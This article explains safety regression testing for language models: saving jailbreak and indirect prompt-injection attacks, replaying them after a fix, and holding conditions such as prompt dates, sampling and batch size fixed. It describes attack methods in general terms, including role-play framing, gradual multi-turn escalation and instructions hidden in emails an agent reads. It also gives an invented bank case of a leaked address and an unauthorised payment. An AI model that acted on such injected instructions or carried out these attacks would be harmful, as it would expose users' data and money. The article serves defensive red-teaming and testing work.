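# Regression testing of model safety: re-running saved attacks to check that fixes hold

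## What a safety regression test is

A safety regression test reruns attacks that once made an AI system misbehave, to find out whether they still work after the system has changed. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that appears, or reappears, when a program changes. In AI systems, these faults are harmful outputs and actions, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, revealing another person's private data or making an unauthorised payment. Developers and outside testers deliberately look for these failures, a practice called red teaming, and developers then change the system to prevent them. Rerunning the old attacks gives the most direct evidence of whether the change worked, but that evidence covers only those attacks.

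### The basic cycle

Suppose a bank offers its customers a support assistant built on a language model. The bank tests the whole target system, which consists of the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), its filters, its tools and its settings. The bank's security team starts with attack objectives. An attack objective is the harmful result an attack is meant to produce, stated without disguise, such as learning another customer's address. An attack is the exact input, or sequence of inputs, that the team sends to the target system in pursuit of an objective. One objective can have many attacks, since the same request can be framed as role-play, written in a less common language or placed inside a document. The attack generator is the program, model or group of people that turns objectives into attacks. In this example, the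 generator supplies 1,000 candidate attacks, the team runs each once, and 280 succeed.

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each attack attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR), calculated from these verdicts, commonly means either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of objectives for which at least one attempt succeeds. If a team sends ten attacks for a single objective and one works, the ASR is 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second, so the percentage means little without its definition.

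The team then stores attacks in a saved attack set, a versioned collection kept unchanged for later runs. Before applying the fix, it measures a baseline, which is the target system's result under the same probe configuration that the re-test will use. The probe configuration is everything besides the attack that determines a test run, including the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the judge. For systems that act through tools, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the tool definitions, the rule for when a run stops and the state of the simulated environment. Since a language model's outputs vary between runs, the team also makes a no-change run, a repeat on the unmodified target system, to see how much the results vary without a fix.

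The team applies a mitigation, or fix, only after recording the baseline. A mitigation is a change meant to stop attacks from succeeding, such as retraining, a new system prompt or a filter. The last step is replay. The team sends the saved attacks again unchanged, with the fix as the only difference in the setup, and compares the results with the baseline.

In work on AI agents, "replay" can also mean reconstructing a past run from its stored record. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on tamper-evident records of agent runs, distinguishes this from re-execution, which presents recorded inputs to a live model and may produce different outputs. A safety regression test needs re-execution because its purpose is to learn what the new system does, and playing back a stored response would only reproduce what the old one did.

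Replay also differs from regeneration, which means producing new attacks for the same objectives, usually against the current target system. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, the documentation of a commercial tool for testing language-model applications, recommends running the existing tests daily and regenerating them weekly or monthly. It separates the two because new tests add variation of their own, which can hide a real change in the system or look like one. A team that switches attack generators can link the old and new results with a bridging run, which tests the old target system with the new generator.

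Saved attacks are also worth replaying after changes other than deliberate fixes. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists "instability under change" among six risks of putting language models into products for fields such as healthcare. A feature that passed its tests can behave differently after the model's provider releases a new version, a colleague edits a prompt template, or the documents that the feature searches change, even if nobody has touched the surrounding product's code.

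### Three questions about a fix

Saying that a fix worked can mean at least three things: the reported failure no longer occurs, nothing that used to be safe has become unsafe, or a new attack that nobody has saved will also fail. Teams often conflate these meanings, and a statement such as "the model passed its regression tests" does not specify which one the speaker means.

Software testers have long had separate names for two of the three. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic curriculum of an international body that certifies testers, uses "confirmation testing" for checking that a fix has removed the original defect. It uses "regression testing" for checking that a change has had no adverse consequences in the repaired component, other components or connected systems. A fix that has passed its confirmation test still needs the regression test. In AI safety, "regression test"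 tends to cover both, which makes it easy to do one and report the other.

The distinction affects what a team has to save. The team needs the attacks that succeeded to confirm that a reported failure is gone. To detect new damage, it also needs attacks that failed before the fix, because the system was already unsafe on the ones that succeeded. It needs some ordinary requests as well, because a fix can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A set made up only of attacks can't reveal this, since a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on it.

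Replaying saved attacks can show whether old failures persist and whether the system now complies with attacks it used to refuse. It can't show whether the system resists new attacks. Suppose the bank installed a filter that blocked only the exact text of each saved attack. Every attack would fail in the replay, yet an attacker could get past the filter by changing a few words. Real fixes are rarely that crude, but the replay result alone can't distinguish a crude fix from a good one. Telling them apart requires running new attacks against the fixed system.

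### An old problem in software

The practice of keeping a test for every fixed bug is much older than language models. SQLite is a widely used database library whose developers do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added test cases that would exhibit it. They say this has produced thousands of tests over the years, all meant to stop old bugs from returning in later versions.

Experience in software security shows that regression tests are worth having and that a narrow fix can achieve little. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, tracks "0-days", vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is available. In a review for the team, Stone (2022) counted 18 of them that year up to 15 June. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched, and four were variants of 0-days from the year before. Stone judged that more comprehensive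 patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18.

The proportion fell slightly over the full year. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 of the 41 detected 0-days, about four in ten, as variants of vulnerabilities that were already public, up from a quarter in 2020. Google cautions that part of this rise may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants, so the rise is weaker evidence than the proportion itself.

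In two of Stone's cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, the vendor blocked the route that the demonstration exploit took but left the underlying flaw in place, so attackers used another route. In a third, on the iPhone, the fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Google's report accordingly calls for patches that are both correct, meaning they end all exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive, meaning they apply the repair everywhere it is needed, including to variants. Replaying the original exploit doesn't fully test for either property. In the Windows and Chromium cases, that exploit would have failed against the patched software even though the flaw remained.

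Other fixes were sound but were later undone. Permanent tests are meant to catch this failure, but they do not always do so. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Developers fixed it in 2013, closing every route to it and adding a test. In December 2016, a large code cleanup across 95 files undid part of the fix, and the flaw remained until January 2022, by which time attackers were using it. When Stone ran the trigger from the 2013 test on the vulnerable version, it did not crash. The test tried one route, which other protections from 2013 still blocked, but the cleanup had reopened a different one. The saved test would therefore have passed throughout the five years, even though the developers had followed good practice at nearly every step.

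### What changes with language models

All of this carries over to AI systems, with complications that ordinary software mostly lacks. Conventional testing, as Zhou notes, relies on deterministic behaviour and a clear standard for the right output, and machine learning systems provide neither. A system can refuse an attack on one attempt and give the harmful answer when the same attack is repeated. Each attack therefore has a success probability, the chance that it succeeds on one attempt against one target system.

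Fixing a model by retraining it or rewriting its system prompt makes some responses less likely and others more likely, including responses to inputs that nobody had in mind. In ordinary software, a programmer can delete the faulty line or make it unreachable. Suppose a fix to a model lowers an attack's success probability from 0.6 to 0.1. A single replay of the attack will probably fail, so the fix will appear to have worked. But an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once.

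Retraining can also unintentionally change which attacks work best. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the safety training of small models (up to one billion parameters) on the same data in a different order. They sampled 20 responses to each jailbreak (a prompt that wraps a harmful request to get past safety training) and compared how often the models failed to refuse. The rates for two such copies were nearly the same overall, with a correlation of 0.984, but the most effective of 91 attack templates on one copy was also the most effective on the other in only 67% of pairs. It is unknown whether large commercial models behave the same way, but the result is a reason not to attribute every change after retraining to the fix.

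*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) is an early account of how regression testing must adapt to language models. It is now dated, since the five models it compared belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. The paper focuses on developers whose provider replaces the model underneath a working application, rather than on attackers. The researchers had the models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when total accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer became wrong in 87.9% of cases. On one of the two datasets, which contained GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, although these made up only 42.5% of the dataset.

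Ma and colleagues drew three recommendations from this. Tests should apply to slices (groups of similar cases) and fail only when a slice's score moves beyond a threshold. Developers should track versions of their prompts as well as of the model. Tests must also allow for outputs that vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word. The last two recommendations apply to safety testing as they stand, but the first needs an addition. A comment filter can tolerate a few flipped labels, whereas a thief needs only one attack that works on the bank's assistant, so a safety team also has to look at individual attacks and try each one several times.

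Finally, a language model can learn from its own tests. Saved attacks are an obvious source of training examples for the next fix, and a model trained on them may have learned to refuse those wordings without learning much about the requests behind them. Test attacks can also get into the training data by accident. When Chang and colleagues assembled public jailbreak prompts for their experiment, they had to drop some that already appeared in the safety-training data, which includes jailbreaks collected from real use. A team that controls its own saved set can guard against this by keeping some attacks, called held-out attacks, from whoever designs or trains the fix.

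## Building the saved attack set

Before the first test run, a team has to decide what to save, because it can replay only what it has kept. Much of what made an attack work, such as the replies the attacker was answering or the document an agent had just opened, is lost when the run ends unless the team has arranged to store it.

### How much of an attack to save

The smallest thing worth storing is the attack's objective, such as "obtain another customer's address". The objective doesn't record how the attack was carried out, so a team that stores only objectives has to generate a new attack at every re-test. A fuller record includes the transformed prompt, which is the exact text that the generator produced from the objective. For a single message to a chat assistant, that text is the whole attack.

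A team might instead store the objective and the name of the transformation, then rebuild the prompt when needed. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, a tool that automatically attacks a model or application, starts from plain requests called seed prompts and applies "attack strategies" to them. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, some strategies only put the text into another encoding, while others need a second generative model to rewrite it. An encoding normally produces the same text every time, so rebuilding the prompt causes no problem. But a model may word its rewrite differently on each run, which makes the rebuilt prompt a new attack. Storing the finished text avoids this and takes up very little space.

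The objective still belongs with the prompt in the saved set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The test sends each system a plain harmful request and then the same request transformed by a jailbreak. With both versions, a team can see whether a fix stopped the request itself or only the disguise. The judge also needs the plain version when a jailbreak obscures the request, and under the benchmark's assessment standard, the judge reads the response in the context of the original seed prompt in such cases.

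### Replaying a conversation

Many attacks take several messages, and some of these are easy to replay. garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models maintained by NVIDIA, has probes (its term for attack modules) that send a fixed conversation and examine only the response to the last turn. Other garak probes write each message in answer to the target's previous reply, which makes them much harder to repeat.

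In an invented example, an attacker first asks a bank's assistant a general question about account security, and the assistant answers with a list. The second message asks for more about "the last item", the third builds on that answer, and after the fourth the assistant gives out another customer's address. The bank then changes the system prompt, and the assistant now answers the first question in one sentence. When the attack is replayed, the second message still asks about "the last item", but there is no list. The assistant asks what the customer means, and the third and fourth messages make even less sense. The replayed attack fails, but a live attacker would have written a different second message to suit the new answer.

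The team has three ways of handling this, and each measures something different.

**Replaying verbatim** means sending the saved user messages in order, whatever the fixed system replies, to test whether the old script still works. It takes little compute and doesn't need the attack generator. If the attack succeeds without being adapted, the weakness is clearly still there. A failed attack is less informative, because the fix may have worked or the saved messages may no longer fit the system's new replies.

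**Branching at the turning point** means loading the saved conversation, including the old system's replies, and then sending the message that drew the harmful answer. PyRIT, the open-source library on which Microsoft built its agent, can represent such a case. Microsoft's *Seed Programming* lists an attack's parameters as an objective, an optional next message and an optional "prepended conversation" that sets up the attack. Every attempt starts from identical text, so differences from the baseline can't come from the earlier conversation. But the fixed system might never have reached that point. If the fix makes the assistant refuse at the second turn, a branch at the fourth skips the refusal and makes the fix look worse than it is. Branching after each turn shows where the fix takes effect. The branch is also a realistic attack wherever an attacker can supply the conversation history,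 as some programming interfaces allow.

**Regenerating the later turns** means keeping the opening message and letting the attack generator respond to the fixed system's replies. This comes closest to what a real attacker would do, and it tests whether the method still reaches the objective. The result also depends on how well the generator performs in each run, so the team has to store the generator's version and settings, run each case several times and measure the baseline in the same way.

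Branching suits the narrow comparison before and after a fix, but regeneration better shows whether the fix would hinder an attacker. A team that uses both should report the results separately, since the rates can differ widely for the same conversation.

The stored transcript may also be incomplete. An attack in the Crescendo family escalates its requests gradually and, when the target refuses, discards the refused turn and tries another. In the reports described in Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, which documents a toolkit for testing agents, the turn count leaves out these discarded refusals, and a separate column counts them. A success reported as four turns may have taken many more attempts. garak's adaptive probes can also edit the history after a refusal, and they can continue from every distinct reply, so that one opening message grows into a tree of conversations. The team should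 store the whole log and mark the path that succeeded, because the number of refusals is part of how much effort the attack takes.

### Replaying an attack on an agent

An agent, a system that acts through tools, can be attacked even when its user does nothing wrong. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent later reads. The user may simply have asked the agent to summarise the day's emails, so a team that saved only the user's message would miss the attack.

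Microsoft builds such tests from harmless user queries and mock tool outputs that contain placeholders, and its agent inserts an attack into the placeholders during the run. The team needs to store the filled-in tool output, because an empty placeholder could receive a different attack next time.

Each agent case also has to point to a stored copy of the tool definitions and the simulated environment. The team restores both from this copy before every attempt. Otherwise, if the first attempt at an unauthorised payment succeeds, the second begins with less money in the account.

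Even from an identical starting state, an agent with the fix may take a different route and never open the poisoned email. The attack then fails without testing the fix, so the log must record whether the agent read the planted text. Alternatively, the team can start each attempt at the point where the tool returns that text, which has the same advantages and drawbacks as branching in a conversation. Microsoft's mock tools currently retrieve synthetic data but do not imitate how real tools behave, so a replay with them is more informative about what the agent reads than about the consequences of its actions.

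### Which cases to keep

The bank's team saves all 280 successful attacks and a random sample of 120 of the 720 that failed, for a total of 400 cases. If the team saved only the successes, it would miss previously failed attacks that now succeed, and its measurement of the change would be biased.

Someone should read the response before a success enters the set. Maple and colleagues found that automated judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, and Microsoft recommends reviewing its agent's results before acting on them because they may include false positives. This example assumes that the reviewers confirmed all 280 verdicts. Reviewers can confirm a verdict without requiring the attack to succeed again. garak's *Reporting* counts an attack that works on one reply in five as a working jailbreak, but a rule that required it to succeed again on one retry would discard it 80% of the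 time.

The team has to draw the failures at random because a hand-picked group, such as attacks that nearly worked, would reveal little about the rest. A sample of 120 from 720 takes one failure in six, and the team records that fraction for later calculations. This sample is large enough to detect widespread damage. If a fix caused 36 of the 720 old failures to succeed every time, the sample would contain about six of them. It could easily miss rarer damage. If only seven of the 720 were affected, the chance that the sample would contain none of them is about 28%. A team with the budget to replay all 720 avoids this risk.

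A random draw may miss something the bank cares about. To check, the team can arrange the cases in a grid with harms on one side and attack families on the other. Maple and colleagues treat these as independent dimensions, because an attacker can use one mechanism to pursue many harms. Their benchmark takes 24 seed prompts from each of 11 harm categories and at least one attack from each of eight categories of mechanism. They file each attack under only its dominant mechanism, so that none counts twice. If the bank's grid has no cases of payment fraud through a planted document, the team searches the 1,000 candidates for some. If the generator never produced any, the team writes some and labels them as additions, separate from the 400, so that hand-picked cases don't distort the random sample.

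Near-duplicates also distort the count. A generator that finds one working trick can produce 50 versions of it, and a fix for that trick then looks like 50 improvements. The team should remove near-duplicates before it knows which attacks succeeded, or at least apply the same rule to successes and failures. In the bank example, the team removed them before settling on the 1,000 candidates. The rule should not be too broad, either. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* explains that DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, merges garak hits that share a probe, a target and a detector into one finding with a count. That suits a list of repairs, but a fix may affect two quite different prompts from the same probe differently, so a replay set should keep both.

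The last group of cases consists of harmless requests that resemble attacks, which the team keeps to measure over-refusal. They are not part of the 400 and do not count towards the ASR. Some should resemble an attack in subject, such as a customer asking to see the address on their own account. Others should resemble one in form, with an ordinary question inside the kind of role-play frame that jailbreaks use. The second type matters because, as Maple and colleagues point out, developers may train a system to recognise the signs of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is harmless. Microsoft notes that its agent's runs contain only adversarial cases, so a team that relies on the agent has to find its harmless requests elsewhere.

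### What to record about each case

Months after the original test, someone who wasn't there will have to decide whether a result matters. The record below is an invented example for one of the bank's 400 cases.

| Field | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | BANK-0147, version 1 | Links results from every later run to the same text |
| Objective and harm | Obtain another customer's address; privacy | Tells the judge what counts as success |
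| Attack family | Role-play, one message | Places the case in the coverage grid |
| Origin | Automated generator, original 1,000 candidates | Separates generated cases from hand-written ones and real incidents |
| Generator version | Generator 2.3, with its model and settings | Shows what produced the attack |
| Date | 2 March 2026 | Shows the age of the attack |
| Reason for inclusion | Confirmed success | Separates the 280 successes from the 120 sampled failures |
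| Expected safe behaviour | Declines to give the address and offers help with the customer's own account | Gives the judge a standard other than bare refusal |
| Severity | High | Sets the order of repair |

Maple and colleagues ran into a problem with the generator's version. They meant to exclude from testing any model that had helped create the attacks, since attacks tuned on a model put it at an unfair disadvantage. After the tests had run, they discovered that one attack had used a model that was also being tested under a slightly different name. They kept the results and calculated the largest possible error. The attack supplied about one eleventh of that model's attack results, so if R is the model's share of unsafe responses under attack, leaving out the attack could lower R by at most (1 − R)/10. For the next version, they plan to check candidates against a recorded list of generator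 models, matching them by checkpoint (the exact saved weights) instead of by name.

Expected safe behaviour needs its own field because refusal is not always the right answer. Microsoft's example policy for agents bans some actions outright but allows others, such as financial transactions, once a human has confirmed them. For the bank, an agent that pauses a suspicious payment and asks for confirmation may have behaved correctly, but a judge that looked only for a refusal would mark it wrong.

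Severity should describe the damage a successful attack would do. DefectDojo derives it from the detector's score, adjusted for the probe family, which is convenient for sorting thousands of hits. But the score reflects detection confidence, which can be high for a mild insult and low for a leaked password, so someone who knows the product should review the ratings.

### Keeping some cases from the people who make the fix

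The people who make the fix need examples of what went wrong, so the team splits the set into cases they may see and held-out cases they may not. The conclusions the team can draw from the later comparison depend on how it splits the set.

If the team assigns individual prompts at random, closely related prompts will end up on both sides of the split, and a model trained on one wording may refuse a held-out variant for superficial reasons. The team should instead assign whole groups, such as all the attacks that grew from one objective or one template. A stricter split holds out an entire attack family to test whether the fix extends to methods its developers never saw. Each side should include both successful attacks and a sample of failed ones.

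MLCommons separates its prompts in two ways. Its general safety benchmark has a public practice set and a private official set, which together hold more than 24,000 prompts per language. Maple and colleagues also used about 15 development prompts to choose how to configure each jailbreak, and they left these prompts out of the benchmark's results. This second separation keeps testers from tuning an attack on the same prompts that they later score, which would make the attack look more effective than it is.

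Held-out cases can leak through reports as well as through copied files. If a report lists the held-out attacks that still succeed, along with the responses, the people fixing the model can patch those cases one by one. They should receive totals by type of harm and attack family instead. If a developer has to read a particular case to understand a failure, the team moves it to the visible set and adds a new held-out case to replace it.

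### What current tools save

Tools that advertise regression testing differ in whether they keep the attacks themselves or only the material from which to make new ones.

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent does both, depending on how a team runs it. When run locally, the agent by default generates ten prompts for each of four risk categories, but a developer can instead supply a file of seed prompts with identifiers, sources and harm labels. The output file stores each conversation with its attack strategy and verdict. A team can reuse the transformed prompts from this file as seeds for the next run. If the team selects no attack strategies for that run, the agent should send the prompts without transforming them again.

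Cloud runs save less for later replay. For tests of forbidden actions, Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* describes a saved list of these actions that the user reviews and approves. The agent generates attack prompts from this list during each run, so the attacks can change between runs while the list stays the same. Microsoft (2025) presents the system as a way to catch regressions early, but a change in the success rate may come from the new prompts. Microsoft also redacts the adversarial inputs from cloud results to avoid exposing developers to them, so a team cannot recover the attacks from those results and replay them.

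PyRIT gives its users more control. They usually keep seeds in a database or in structured text files, and the code in Microsoft's *Sending Prompts* loads a dataset by name and reuses any stored earlier conversation. An older guide, Microsoft's *Resending Prompts Using Memory Labels Example*, shows how to retrieve sent prompts by label and send them again, which is replay in the strict sense. RAMPART, a Microsoft framework built on PyRIT, turns red-team findings into permanent tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes tests of adversarial and benign scenarios that developers can run automatically on every code change. When developers give an agent a new tool, they can add its safety test in the same code change, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

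garak combines what its developers call static, dynamic and adaptive probes. A fixed list of prompts will be the same in the next scan if the garak version and settings are the same. At the other extreme, one probe uses a language model to write attacks in reaction to the target's replies. garak's configuration accepts a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, but leaves it blank by default. Even with a seed, an adaptive probe will send different messages once the target's replies change.

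After a scan, garak writes a report of all attempts and a hit log of the successful ones. A team has to draw its sample for the saved set from the full report, because the hit log omits failed attempts. The team also has to replay the attacks itself, because the command list for garak 0.17.2.pre1 has no option for resending a hit log.

Promptfoo saves the tests it generates to a file. One command re-runs those tests unchanged, while another, with a "force" option, generates new ones. A team should put a copy of the file under version control before using the second command.

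Researchers were storing attacks for reuse before these products did much of that work for developers. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, paired a fixed set of harmful behaviours with openly published attack artifacts and shared evaluation settings. Its creators required submissions to be released openly, so anyone could rerun the same attacks on another model. But Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train on open prompts and tune their systems to open judges, which raises scores without making the systems more robust.

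### Storage and access

A saved attack set is a collection of working methods for causing harm, and the stored responses may be more dangerous than the prompts. MLCommons has published an unusually full account of how it handles its own. It publishes its methods, taxonomy, scoring rubric and overall results, but withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates, transformation procedures, code and detailed configurations. Maple and colleagues explain that publishing the withheld material would make misuse easier, especially against models with openly available weights, which nobody can patch centrally. It would also let developers optimise their models for the test.

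Because a published result can't be taken back, they based each decision to publish on the worst harm the material could realistically cause. They asked, among other things, how severe and widespread that harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. Information about a weapon deserves more caution if knowledge is the main thing an attacker lacks.

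Outsiders cannot rerun secret attacks to check the published figures. To allow some checking, MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. MLCommons says this has so far included a review of the attack implementations by one member organisation, which is far less outside scrutiny than an open benchmark receives.

The bank can apply the same approach on a smaller scale. Most staff need only totals, the people making the fix need the visible cases, and a few testers need everything. The replay program can read the held-out attacks and return verdicts without showing anyone the text. This protects developers in the way Microsoft's redaction is meant to, while keeping the attacks available for replay.

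Running the test exposes the attacks too. MLCommons limited its first full release to open-weight models partly so that it could control data retention and protect the prompts. If the bank's assistant runs on another company's model, every replay sends the held-out attacks to that company. Unless the company agrees not to keep the attacks or train on them, the bank has to assume after the first run that the company has seen them.

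## Holding the test conditions fixed

The bank now has 400 saved attacks to replay. The team can credit a fix for a drop in successful attacks only if nothing else changed between the runs before and after it. Even if the team changes nothing else, the provider may update the model, and in some systems the prompt text changes every day.

The team can pin a setting, that is, hold it at a stated value in both runs, and it can log the value each run actually used. It should log pinned settings too, because a setting everyone believes is fixed sometimes differs between runs.

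### What to pin and log

| Setting | What to pin and log | What goes wrong if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact version, or a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) of the weights | The new model refuses or complies for reasons unrelated to the fix |
| Chat template and rendered prompt | The template's version and the full text that the model received | A new template puts different text around an unchanged attack |
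| Date in the prompt | One stated date, or the same few dates in both runs | Attacks that only just worked stop working, and some that failed may start |
| System prompt | The full text | A colleague's edit blocks an attack or lets one through |
| Filters | Versions and thresholds for inputs and outputs | A stricter filter stops attacks that would still get past the model |
| Tools | Definitions, permissions and the environment's starting state | An agent that has lost its payment tool can't make an unauthorised payment, so the attack fails |
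| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p (a cutoff that excludes unlikely words), seed and reasoning setting | A higher temperature makes rare responses more common, including harmful ones |
| Token limit | The maximum length of a response | A lower limit cuts a response off before the harmful part |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per attack, and how errors count | More attempts give each attack more chances to succeed |
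| Software version | The server program and its libraries | An upgrade changes the arithmetic, and sometimes the outcome |
| Numeric precision and hardware | The number format, and the type and number of GPUs | Rounding changes, which can tip a near-tie between two words |
| Batch size | How many requests the server processes together | The same prompt can produce different text |

The log should also record the judge's version and, if the system uses filters, which component stopped each attack. If the bank's fix is a new system prompt and a colleague tightens the output filter in the same week, the filter might catch every harmful response. The ASR would then drop to zero, but the team would learn nothing about the new prompt. The team also needs a rule for scoring errors, because if the test program counts a timed-out request as a failed attack, a busy server will make the assistant look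 safer.

The reasoning setting controls whether a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it can change which failures a test detects. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the tests could not distinguish a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This is one small model that Kaplan damaged on purpose, but operators do turn reasoning down to save time and money. A team that tests only with reasoning on could miss a failure that appears with it off, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

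### The date in the system prompt

A chat template is code, shipped with a model, that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. Many recent templates write the current date into that text, so the prompt containing a saved attack can differ slightly from day to day. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measures how much this matters.

The researchers took 786 jailbreak prompts from six attack families. All had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, when the prompt carried the date 26 April 2026. An automated judge had scored the responses, and the researchers kept only attacks that scored above 0.6, although 0.5 counted as a success. When they replayed the attacks with the original date and all other settings unchanged, all 786 responses matched the stored ones byte for byte.

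Then they changed only the date. With each of eight dates drawn at random from 2024 to 2026, between 67.9% and 84.9% of the attacks still succeeded. A team that had saved these attacks in April, applied a fix that did nothing and replayed them under one of those dates would have reported a drop in ASR of 15 to 32 percentage points.

Although 54.3% of the attacks failed under at least one of the eight dates, only 2.5%, or about 20 attacks, failed under all eight. This is probably because the researchers had selected attacks that succeeded under one particular date, and some had only just succeeded, so a small change to the prompt was enough to make them fail. Attacks that had narrowly failed could have succeeded under a different date, but the study did not replay any.

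The ordinary benchmarks in the same study support this explanation. The researchers gave six models four sets of test questions, and moving the date by one day switched a median 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2%. Between two dates drawn from the three-year range, the median was 6.6%, but total scores moved by only about two percentage points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. A set that contains only successes can show only losses, so the bank's 120 sampled failures are also useful here for showing movement in the other direction.

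The effect of the date also varied by type of attack. Across the plausible dates, 43% to 92% of GPTFuzzer attacks still worked, compared with 81% to 93% of ReNeLLM attacks. The same change of date could therefore have quite different effects on two saved sets with different mixes of attack types.

Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation stacks, the programs that send test prompts to models and score the answers, and found that none held the date in the prompt fixed by default. A team also cannot always work out that date from the day of the run. In one leaderboard's logs from 27 September 2024, the prompts carried the template's fallback date, 26 July 2024. In some other templates, a developer's own system prompt replaces the part that contains the date. Only the rendered prompt shows which date, if any, the model received.

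Keeping the other test conditions fixed took care. In a pilot with 32 of the saved attacks, upgrading one software library changed ten responses and two verdicts. Processing four attacks at a time instead of one changed 28 responses and made nine attacks fail. In the benchmark tests, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, often reached the token limit before finishing. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it gave no final answer to 28 of 96 tasks in one benchmark, and this rose to 42 with a different date. If a judge treated unfinished responses as safe, the ASR would drop even though the model had not refused anything, so testers should count them separately in the log.

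These results come from small open models with at most 24 billion parameters, all using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one). The replays covered only two Llama models. On the second, Llama-3.1-8B, 472 of the attacks also worked, and 84% to 90% of those still worked after a change to a plausible date. The attacks ran without a developer's system prompt, whereas the bank's assistant has one. The size of the effect on a large commercial model is unknown, but pinning the date takes almost no effort.

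Some chat templates accept a date as a setting, and for others the team can edit the template or override the system prompt. Using the same date makes two runs comparable, but the deployed assistant will see a new date every day. To check whether an attack has stopped working regardless of the date, a team should replay it under several dates and use the same dates for the baseline.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

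Developers often set a model's temperature to zero and fix the seed to make its outputs repeatable. These settings remove the random choice between tokens, but the arithmetic that produces the token probabilities still varies on a shared server.

Results vary because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

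A shared server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide long sums among the chip's processing cores differently for a small batch than for a large one. This changes the order of the additions, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities.

Usually this makes no difference, because one token is well ahead of the rest. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a case where it did make a difference. In one answer to a question, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two responses can diverge further after such a switch. If the near-tie comes where a response turns towards refusing or complying, the attack's outcome can change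 too.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one harmless prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while eight wrote "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of seven or eight billion parameters on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On a larger set of maths problems, more than 90% of that model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. Small differences have more room to grow in long responses, which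 makes reasoning models harder to test consistently.

The two sources disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the unpredictable timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab replies that generating text normally involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first, so an identical batch gives an identical result. It attributes the changes to variation in the batch, which a team with its own server can control. The 786 byte-identical replays support this account, since Zahran and colleagues got them on parallel hardware by sending attacks one at a time with the software held fixed.

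A team that needs larger batches can use batch-invariant kernels, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses were identical, although in a separate speed test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, an open-source model server. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the output of these kernels depends on the type of GPU, so the hardware still has to stay the same. Using 32-bit numbers throughout is simpler but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

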